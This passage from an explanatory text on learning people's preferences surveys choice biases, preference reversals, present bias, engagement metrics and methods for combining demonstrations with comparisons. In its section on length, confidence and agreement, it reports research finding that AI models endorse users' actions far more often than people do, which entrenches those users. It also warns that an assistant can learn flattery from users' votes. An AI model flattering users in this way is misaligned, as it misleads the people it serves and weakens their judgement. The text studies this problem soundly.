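Real biases can be much stronger. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Almost nobody thought that position had affected their choice.

Swapping the sides exposes this bias. The email user picks the warm draft 69 per cent of the time when it is on the right and 55 per cent when it is on the left. The log-odds are 0.8 and 0.2. Their average, 0.5, is the true gap, and half their difference, 0.3, is the bias towards the right-hand side. An analyst who can't rerun the comparisons can include position in the model, as Chen does for ratings of AI responses.

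### Choosing and pricing

How an analyst asks a question can also change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

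The students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time but put the higher price on the riskier one 88 per cent of the time. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions. People chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher in 42.5 per cent of the responses, and made the opposite reversal in only 3.1 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that no rates of random error in the two tasks could produce these figures from one underlying preference.

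Reversals also occurred when people played for real money. Fourteen men answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets. Six reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. The experimenter pointed out the inconsistency to eleven of the men. If they held firm, the experimenter explained how someone could profit from it by selling them the riskier bet at the price they had set, swapping it for the safer one and buying that back for less. Two still refused to change their answers.

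In a further experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but had no effect on their prices. The possible winnings predicted which bet they priced higher, but not which they chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards too little. An analyst who relies on prices will therefore give too much weight to large prizes and think the person keener on long shots than their choices suggest. Collecting both prices and choices for a few of the same options is enough to reveal the problem.

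### The most important feature

Choices have their own distortion. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people picked the first, which makes sense only if saving a life is worth at least $614,000 to them. Other people saw the same programmes with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4 per cent gave figures that implied a preference for the first.

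In the prominence effect, people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they match them by filling in a missing number to make them equally attractive. People can easily justify choosing the programme that saves more lives without working out how much money to trade for each life, but they need that rate to fill in a missing cost. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found the same pattern in other tasks. Judgements of how strongly people preferred an option resembled choices, judgements of its equivalent in money resembled matching, and ratings fell in between.

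Suppose the email user cares most about warmth. Their clicks might imply that they would accept 200 extra words for it, but when asked how many they would accept, they might say 120. The assistant should use 200 to predict clicks. To find out the user's considered judgement, it can show them both numbers and ask which looks right.

### One draft or two

Comparing drafts side by side can change which qualities matter to the person judging them. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Students who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one ($24 against $20).

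Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can judge the number of entries by comparison. Hsee tested this with two candidates for a programming job, one with better grades and the other with more experience of a particular programming language. Students who judged one candidate at a time had a much clearer idea of how good the grades were than of how good the experience was (3.7 against 2.1 on a four-point scale). As predicted, they offered the candidate with better grades a higher salary. Students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the one with more experience.

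When people judge each option on its own, they can favour the one that contains fewer good things. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set with the same 24 dishes, seven more intact ones and some broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they preferred the larger set.

Which judgement counts as biased depends on how the person will experience the option. An email user who sees a 100-word draft beside a 200-word one notices that the second is twice as long. The recipient sees only one email and may not think about its length, but will notice whether it is friendly. Pairwise comparisons of drafts may therefore put too much weight on length. To check, the assistant can sometimes show a single draft, ask "Would you send this?", and see whether length matters less to the user's answers.

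### Decoys

A third option can change the choice between the other two even if hardly anyone picks it. In a 1992 study, Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When the offer also included a less attractive pen, 46 per cent took the elegant pen and 2 per cent took the less attractive one. The less attractive pen was a decoy, an option that makes a similar but better one look good.

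No random utility model can explain the rise in the elegant pen's share, whatever the distribution of its errors, because in such a model an extra option can only take choices away from the existing ones. A logit fitted to each group separately would estimate the elegant pen's utility as 0.58 below that of the money without the decoy and 0.12 below it with the decoy.

Simonson and Tversky also found that people are more likely to choose an option when it is in the middle of the range. A user who sees drafts of 100, 200 and 300 words may pick 200 because it seems a safe compromise. An assistant can test this by offering 200, 300 and 400 words next time. If the user now picks 300, their choices depend more on which lengths are offered than on how long they want emails to be. To test for a decoy effect, the assistant can remove the decoy draft and repeat the comparison.

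### Length, confidence and agreement

People can prefer an AI response for features that don't make it better. In Chen's analysis, a response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, after accounting for the model that wrote it and the other features measured. Scores rose by 1.93 points per standard deviation of lists and headings, and fell by 2.14 per standard deviation of refusal and disclaimer language. But longer responses often contain more information, so their higher scores don't show that people judged them wrongly.

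An experiment with lawyers comes closer to separating length from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked lawyers to compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. For 300 of the comparisons, the researchers then replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the better one. The same lawyers had preferred the better document 70.3 per cent of the time before the change, and preferred it 43.7 per cent of the time afterwards.

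Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q, by assuming that the new version reversed only the effect of length:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the better document's advantage was associated with its length. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers' preference for the longer text was partly justified.

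The preference for longer responses varies a good deal between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in its preference data averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 per cent. An assistant therefore shouldn't apply a standard correction for length to every user. It can instead test each user by padding a draft of a kind they tend to reject. If the user picks the padded draft but cuts the padding before sending it, their clicks overstate how much they like length.

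Confidence and agreement can also distort judgements. Chen cites research showing that people overestimate how factual assertive responses are and prefer responses that agree with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received these agreeable answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also rated the answers higher in quality.

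A user who wants honest advice but votes for answers that agree with them will teach the assistant to flatter them. One check is to present the user's plan as a stranger's and ask which of two assessments is better. If the user prefers the critical assessment only when the plan is presented as a stranger's, the analyst should give that preference more weight than the one they expressed about their own plan. To check for a bias towards confident answers, the assistant can vary how confident an answer sounds while keeping its facts the same.

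### Temptation and delay

Demonstrations avoid many of these problems, since nobody designs the options or words the question. But they also record people giving in to temptation and putting things off. Psychologists often describe this present bias with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose a user with k = 1 needs to write a difficult email. Writing it takes 2 units of effort immediately and brings a benefit of 3.5 the next day. This morning, writing it today is worth −2 + 3.5 ÷ 2 = −0.25, and writing it tomorrow is worth −2 ÷ 2 + 3.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17. The user therefore puts it off until tomorrow, and does the same every morning. An analyst who assumes that the user makes no mistakes and values the future as much as the present will conclude that the email is worth less than 2 to the user. The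 assistant might then stop reminding the user about it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed how a model can allow for present bias. In their example, a simulated person eats at a doughnut shop on two trips. On a third, the person takes a longer route that avoids passing a doughnut shop, and eats at a vegetarian café. Under a standard model, the choices suggest that the person prefers doughnuts and went to the café in error. A model that includes temptation can explain the detour, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

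Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought the person preferred the café. Neither figure is far from a half, so the example mainly shows that the most frequent choice needn't be the preferred one. Evans and colleagues also found that false beliefs can explain the same behaviour. Someone who takes the longer route may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

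The detour is still a useful clue. People who expect to be tempted leave their cards at home, delete apps or ask a friend to check on them, which would make no sense if they simply preferred the tempting option. An analyst can also compare what people choose for next week with what they choose when the moment comes. If the email user willingly schedules an hour on Thursday for the difficult email but never starts it unscheduled, the delay is poor evidence that they don't care about it.

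### Habit

When people choose out of habit, an analyst who infers their preferences from their choices overestimates how much they like their usual option. In a 2011 study by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn-eating habit ate about as much week-old popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked the stale popcorn. An analyst who measured only how much they ate would have found no preference for freshness.

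Interrupting a routine can help show whether someone repeats a choice out of habit or because they prefer it. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one in twenty commuters who had to find another route during a 2014 strike on the London Underground kept to it afterwards. Their earlier journeys had been misleading evidence of which route was best for them, though some may not have known about the better one. An assistant can create a smaller interruption by suggesting a different route once and seeing whether the commuter returns to the old one.

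### An audit of a Twitter feed

A social media feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement treats clicks, replies and time spent as signs of what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption with 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then said, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

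Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones to the algorithm's by 0.18 standard deviations, and the algorithm's were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so an analyst with only the usage data would have concluded that it served them better.

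Treating engagement as preference therefore gives too much weight to whatever provokes a reaction. But the small overall advantage shows that engagement had some value as evidence, and the problem would have been easy to miss without looking at politics separately. A platform could ask each user about a small sample of posts and compare the answers with their engagement, one topic at a time.

Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's tweets by these answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each person had only about twenty tweets to draw on, so the effect might be smaller with a larger pool. Still, it suggests that stated preferences can reflect people's loyalties as well as their considered judgement.

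### Money, manners and invented answers

In a 2005 meta-analysis, James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies that compared hypothetical with real willingness to pay. The median hypothetical value was 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies found far larger gaps.

The exaggeration barely affects the estimated trade-offs if it is proportionally the same for every feature. A user who says that a warm email is worth 20p and cutting a hundred words is worth 10p might pay only about 15p and 7p, but warmth would still be worth about twice as much. To check whether the user exaggerates some answers more than others, the assistant can make a few randomly chosen answers binding. For example, if a user says they would accept 200 extra words for warmth, the next email they have to read might be warm but 200 words longer.

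People also describe themselves as better than they are. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau compared university graduates' survey answers with the university's records. Graduates reported embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, more accurately in a web survey than to an interviewer on the telephone. Users describing what they want from an assistant may likewise overstate how much they value criticism and understate how much they enjoy praise. A private form should reduce this bias, but an assistant that chats like a person might bring some of it back. Comparing users' answers with their choices can also help detect the bias, though a gap between them doesn't prove that the answers were insincere.

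Some answers don't reflect an existing preference. In a survey in Cincinnati, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. People can invent reasons too. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most 26 per cent of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually explained why they had picked the face they had rejected.

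The answers people invent when they have no preference don't lean in a fixed direction and tend to follow the wording of the question. An assistant can offer "no preference" as an answer and ask again a week later in different words. If the user said they wanted "professional" emails last week and says "relaxed" today, the assistant should give little weight to either answer.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

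Even after these checks, the analyst's model of the person will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts.

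In the worst case, a small error in the model of how a person behaves can cause a large error in the reward inferred from their demonstrations. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is so far from the estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person deviates from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do.

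Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result for behaviour that responds to rewards in an orderly way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The formal condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward's parameters change. If both the person and the model satisfy it, then

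expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. This result assumes that the data would determine the reward if the model were right. It also depends on a log-concavity condition, which Hong and colleagues show is violated in a simple navigation task.

They also give an upper limit on the divergence that present bias can cause when it is modelled as discounting the future by a constant factor at each step. But this limit can be too loose to be reassuring. For example, if a person can take five actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the true one is 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 100. By comparison, the divergence between the email user's 62 per cent and an even split is about 0.03.

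Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers gradually changed a model of a near-perfect pilot to be more like the human players, their estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. However, the game had only one unknown, and each change brought the model closer to the players' actual behaviour. A researcher who corrects one bias in a model of a real person can't be sure that the correction will bring the model closer to that person's behaviour.

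Skalse and Abate instead ask which errors each standard model is robust to. The Boltzmann model that values a future state by its best action alone is fairly robust. It identifies the best action correctly as long as the person takes that action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The user who clicks the wrong draft 10 per cent of the time meets this condition, but the user who can't write a short warm email doesn't, because they never produce the kind of email they like best.

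Errors about how a person values the future are more dangerous. Suppose the commuter values each step of a journey a tenth less than the one before. Adding 90 points to the ugly street and taking 100 from each road beyond it wouldn't change their behaviour, because they discount the 100 to 90. But an assistant that counts every step in full should value the trip by the river at 1 with the original rewards and at −9 with the new ones. If it also assumes that the commuter counts every step in full, it will draw the same conclusion from their behaviour in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

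An analyst can limit the error by ruling out rewards this extreme, which are implausible for a commute. The example still suggests concentrating on the model's assumptions about foresight and about what the person is able to do. A mistake in those can reverse the ranking of the options, while getting the exact rate of random mistakes wrong often leaves the best option unchanged.

| Bias | Kind of evidence | Direction of the error | Check |
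|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Comparisons | Favours features that usually appear on the preferred side | Swap the sides |
| Choosing or pricing | Comparisons and prices | Prices give large winnings too much weight | Ask for both on the same options |
| Prominence | Comparisons | More weight on the most important feature than in matching | Ask for the number that would make the options equal |
| Side-by-side viewing | Comparisons | More weight on features that are hard to judge alone | Show one option at a time |
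| Decoys and compromises | Choices among three or more | Favours the option that beats the decoy, or the middle one | Remove or move the third option |
| Length, confidence, agreement | Comparisons of AI responses | Usually too much weight on each | Change one while keeping the content the same |
| Present bias | Demonstrations | Too little weight on later costs and benefits | Compare with choices made in advance |
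| Habit | Demonstrations | Too much weight on the usual option | Interrupt the routine |
| Engagement | Activity logs | Too much weight on what provokes a reaction | Ask about a sample, topic by topic |
| Hypothetical payment | Statements | Sums of money too high | Make some answers binding |
| Social desirability | Statements | Too much weight on admirable qualities | Use a private form |
| Invented answers | Statements | Follows the wording of the question | Offer "no preference" and ask again in other words |

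## Choosing which evidence to collect and combining it

Swapping the sides of a comparison, offering "no preference" and asking again in other words all take up the user's time. An email assistant can't run every check on every preference, so it needs to work out which question, or which piece of the user's writing, it would learn the most from.

### Information per answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and the toss of a coin with two heads has none. If an answer has two options, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its uncertainty is

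H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is never more than one bit, so a pairwise comparison can't convey more than one bit either. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, work out how much a question should tell a robot on average:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's preferences were known, since people don't always pick the better option.

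Suppose the assistant thinks the email user's weight on an extra hundred words is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. It shows the user two equally warm drafts, one a hundred words longer than the other. The assistant considers either choice equally likely, so H(answer) is one bit. With β = 1, the user picks the better draft only 62 per cent of the time, so 0.96 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain even if the assistant knew the weight. The click therefore provides 0.04 bits of information about the weight. With β = 4, the user picks the better draft 88 per cent of the time, and the click provides 0.47 bits, about eleven times as much.

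The assistant may not be able to make the user more consistent, but it can ask an easier question by comparing drafts that differ more in length. If β is 1 and one draft is four hundred words longer than the other, their rewards differ by 2 points, and the click again provides 0.47 bits of information.

An older rule for choosing questions, volume removal, in effect looks for questions whose answers are all equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical options is a perfect question by this rule, although the answer would reveal nothing. They also describe a car that has learned only that its passenger likes to merge at 20 to 30 miles per hour. To split that range in half, the car could ask whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but no passenger could tell the difference. In their user studies, with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm,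 participants rated the questions chosen by the information formula as significantly easier.

An assistant can also use the formula to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information each question is expected to provide, and prove that the robot should stop once the penalty exceeds the information for every question. Suppose β is 4 and the assistant sets the penalty for the user's effort at 0.1 bits per question. The first question about length is expected to provide 0.47 bits. After one answer the assistant is 88 per cent confident, and asking again is expected to provide 0.21 bits. If the second answer agrees with the first, the assistant is 98 per cent confident and a third question would be expected to provide only 0.04 bits, so it stops. If the second answer contradicts the first, the assistant is as uncertain as it was at the start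 and should ask again.

It is hard to decide how much of the user's time a bit of information is worth. A bit about how they like to write to friends may not be worth ten seconds, but one about whether the assistant may reply to their employer probably is.

### When a click tells more than an email

A demonstration can carry more than one bit, but only if the person reliably produces the option they like best.

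Suppose the user has a favourite among four unusual email sign-offs, and the assistant assigns each a 1/4 probability of being the favourite, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. The favourite adds 1 to an email's reward, and every other sign-off adds nothing. The assistant can show the user two of the four and ask which is better, or it can look at how the user ends an email of their own, where they might also use any of sixteen ordinary sign-offs.

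| β | Information in one comparison | Information in one email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 0.24 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 4 | 0.44 bits | 1.27 bits |

At β = 1, the user ends nearly three-quarters of their emails with an ordinary sign-off, which gives no evidence about the other four. The assistant learns more from a comparison, which leaves out the ordinary sign-offs. At β = 4, the user writes their favourite 74 per cent of the time, so one email is almost enough to identify it. A comparison is now less informative, because half of the possible pairs don't include the favourite.

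Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same crossover with simulated people moving across grids of coloured tiles. Each simulated person had one β across all kinds of evidence. The best demonstration was more informative than the best comparison when β was high, and less informative when β was low. They used a small artificial example to explain why. People who choose noisily tend to end up with one of the many middling options that reveal little, and a well-chosen comparison removes those options. But a comparison can also be about the wrong thing, and this becomes more likely the more there is to learn.

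A person probably has a different β for each kind of evidence. For example, someone who is bad at steering a robot arm can still easily tell which of two movements is better.

### Measuring consistency on known goals

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β from tasks with known goals. Suppose the email user is choosing drafts for a stranger whose utility is known to fall by 0.5 for each extra hundred words. If two drafts differ by a hundred words and the user picks the shorter one 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 1.0, so β is 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

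In the simulations, each person gave five pieces of evidence for each of four known goals. The program found the β that made this evidence most likely, then used that β to interpret five pieces of evidence about an unknown goal. When people were very inconsistent, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and almost as well as knowing the true β.

Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the email user dislikes length but clicks on the longer of two drafts by mistake, and the assistant starts with even odds between weights of −0.5 and +0.5. Its confidence in the true weight, −0.5, falls to 38 per cent if it assumes β = 1, to 12 per cent if it assumes β = 4, and to less than 1 per cent if it assumes β = 10. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person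 never errs, the true reward function fits the evidence as well as any other at every assumed β, but a low β makes the analyst slower to become confident.

They therefore recommend guessing low. This is good advice for picking the best option, but in the simulations it made the estimated sizes of the rewards less accurate, which matters when an assistant has to weigh risks. Guessing low can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of evidence. In one simulation, people were very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons, made poor choices about which to ask for, and learned less.

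Fitting β can also limit the damage from bias, because the analyst then gives the evidence less weight. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who was short-sighted and paid too much attention to extreme rewards. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than moving at random. Assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37, fitting β gave 0.11, and knowing the exact biases gave 0.05. But fitting β didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen next.

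Seven people then tried the same task, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding whenever the player didn't press a key. For the comparisons, people had as long as they liked and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four goals and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β did better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not detectably better for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest improvement came when the program could choose which kind of evidence to use (p = 0.0001).

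These p-values may overstate the certainty, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and each person's trials probably resemble each other. People may also be less consistent when choosing by their own values than when choosing for a stranger. If the stranger wants short emails, the user can count the words, but a user deciding how friendly they want to sound has nothing to count.

### Four emails or five hundred clicks

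Most people have had far more practice at writing emails than at steering a sliding marker. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested how much a language model can learn from fewer than ten examples of a person's writing. Their method, DITTO, first trains the model briefly on the examples. The model then writes its own versions, learns to prefer the user's examples to them, and repeats this with new versions. It also learns to prefer its later attempts to its earlier ones.

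Sixteen people, many of them PhD students who were used to writing prompts, each supplied four emails. They could edit a draft by GPT-4 or write from scratch, and those who edited often changed nearly half of the text. Each person then made 20 comparisons between emails written for new tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no information about the person | 27.3% |
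| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, a small model, trained on the four emails | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 68.8% |

DITTO won significantly more often than every other method. The models are from 2023, so the gaps might differ with current ones. But the result fits the evidence on tastes that are hard to describe, since people who could revise their own prompts got no better results than the same model did when given four of their emails.

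Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, and concluded that demonstrations need at most about a tenth as much data. One of the researchers wrote four emails as demonstrations for DITTO, then judged 500 pairs of drafts by Mistral. Training on these comparisons brought the results no closer to DITTO's. When the drafts came from a version of Mistral already trained on the four emails, the comparisons helped, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO.

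This test favoured demonstrations in several ways. Its only participant had helped to develop DITTO and had their ideal emails in mind while judging the pairs. Nobody chose the pairs to be informative. The comparisons also came from a fixed set of drafts, whereas DITTO kept generating new ones to compare with the emails. This mattered in another test, where DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1 to 57.3 per cent when Shaikh and colleagues made it generate all its drafts at the start.

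Counting examples also leaves out how long each one takes. If an email takes five minutes to write and a comparison takes thirty seconds, four emails take 20 minutes and 500 comparisons take more than four hours. Demonstrations would still be more efficient, but by a factor of about 12 rather than 125.

So the test doesn't establish a tenfold advantage, but the reason for DITTO's success is convincing. The researcher's emails about ice cream for the lab included the phrase "EYE SCREAM". A standard model is unlikely ever to write this, so the researcher probably couldn't have chosen it from random pairs of the model's drafts.

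A robotics experiment with a similar number of people had the opposite result. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), 15 people taught a robot arm to reach for a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well both ways. The participants significantly preferred the robot that had learned mostly from comparisons. Many found it hard to steer the arm with a keyboard, and some of the robots that learned only from demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that they didn't reach for the target at all.

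The two experiments are consistent because people can produce roughly the email they want but not the arm movement they want. Demonstrations therefore have a high β for emails and a low β for arm movements. An assistant that helps with a user's emails and edits their holiday videos should probably learn from the emails the user writes and the video edits they choose.

### Effort

Comparisons should at least be less work than demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, checked this by having 12 people teach a simulated robot through comparisons and fill in a standard workload questionnaire. They compared the answers with those of 12 people from an earlier study, who had demonstrated corrections by moving a real robot arm by hand.

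| Workload | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. Comparisons required no pushing, but there was no clear evidence that they took less mental effort. The study had few participants, and different people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Palan and colleagues also found no sign that people thought their mixed method was easier than giving demonstrations alone, partly because they had to wait about 45 seconds for the program to prepare each question.

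For an email assistant, most of the physical advantage disappears, since clicking and typing are both light work. Using emails the user has already written saves more effort because it requires no extra work from them, though they may reasonably want to decide which ones the assistant can read.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

To combine several kinds of evidence about a candidate reward function r, an assistant can apply Bayes' rule with a separate β for each kind:

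P(r | everything) ∝ P(r) × P(demonstrations | r, β₁) × P(comparisons | r, β₂) × P(statements | r, β₃)

Separate values of β matter because they set how much weight each kind of evidence gets. Suppose the assistant again starts with even odds between length weights of −0.5 and +0.5. It has three emails in which the user chose to be brief, and one comparison in which the user picked a draft a hundred words longer than the other. If β is 1 for everything, each item shifts the log-odds by 0.5, and the assistant is 73 per cent confident that the user dislikes length. If the user is much more careful when comparing drafts, with a β of 4 for comparisons, the one comparison shifts the log-odds by 2. That outweighs the three emails, and the assistant's confidence that the user dislikes length drops to 38 per cent.

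Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed. Three emails the user adapted from one template are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. An assistant that treats an edited draft as both a comparison and an example of the user's writing counts the same act twice.

### Demonstrations first

Palan and colleagues used this approach to combine a few demonstrations with comparisons. The demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of the reward function, and the comparisons then refine it. In tests with simulated people, the robot learned as much from one demonstration and ten comparisons as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving game, 35 in a spacecraft landing game and 20 with a robot arm.

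More demonstrations didn't always help. With three demonstrations instead of one, the robot learned clearly faster in the landing game but more slowly with the arm. Palan and colleagues attributed the slower learning to the poorer quality of the arm demonstrations, which made the robot too confident in the wrong rewards, so it had to use questions to correct the error. A smaller β for the demonstrations would have given them less weight.

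Bıyık and colleagues extended the method and proved that collecting the demonstrations first is at least as informative, on average, as collecting them last. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is collected, but an assistant that has already seen it can choose better questions. If the sent folder shows that the user likes short emails, the assistant can ask about warmth instead of length. In simulations, the advantage of starting with demonstrations was consistent but small.

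This result is about which kind of evidence to collect first, assuming that the assistant will collect both. It doesn't show that demonstrations are worth asking for, and Ghosal and colleagues' crossover suggests that sometimes they aren't. An email assistant can easily start with demonstrations, because the user's sent emails exist before it asks its first question.

Merker and colleagues deal with demonstrations that are good in some respects and careless in others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but ignore how close it passes to a person. A robot that treats every part of the demonstration as deliberate will conclude that the person doesn't mind hot coffee passing near them. Their method uses variation among the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected. It resets those features to complete uncertainty, keeps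 what the robot learned about the others, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The information formula then selects questions about the neglected features without further instruction. In simulations, this improved the robot's performance by 13 per cent on average after five comparisons.

The robot can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. In the study with 12 people, this made the questions easier and the learned rewards better. One participant found the cue helpful, but another wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature against the others. The simulations suggest that this concern was justified. When the robot was unsure about only one feature, focused answers improved its behaviour at first but then began to make it worse. Someone who considers only the robot's distance from the person shows that they want it to be large,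 but not how much closer to the laptop they would let the robot go in exchange.

### Learning from everything at once

When an analyst combines evidence by exact calculation, the order makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Order can matter when training a large neural network. Developers usually train a reward model on demonstrations first and then on comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) points out that the model may forget what it learned in the first stage.

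Their method, LEOPARD, trains on both kinds of evidence together by turning everything into rankings. A comparison ranks the chosen option above the other. A demonstration ranks above everything the learning system has done or will do, and an example of what not to do ranks below all of these. If the person has ranked their demonstrations, LEOPARD uses that ranking too. It uses the Boltzmann formula for the probability of choosing each item in a ranking over everything below it, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. In tests with simulated people and a limited amount of evidence, LEOPARD did much better than training on demonstrations first and comparisons second. Brown and colleagues also found that a mixture of evidence was often better than one kind alone.

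Ranking demonstrations at the top is a mistake when the assistant should do better than its user. For example, the email user can't write an email that is both short and warm. LEOPARD would rank their long, warm emails above the assistant's short, warm ones, although the user prefers the short ones. Comparisons between the long and short emails could correct this, but only if there are enough of them to outweigh the rankings.

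*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) estimates one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and interventions that stop the system. It gives each kind of evidence its own likelihood instead of converting one kind into another. Under its model of ratings, for example, a person gives four stars when their noisy impression falls between two thresholds, and the thresholds for different ratings needn't be evenly spaced. A neural network learns an average reward and a margin of uncertainty for each action, so the method can handle larger problems than exact calculation can.

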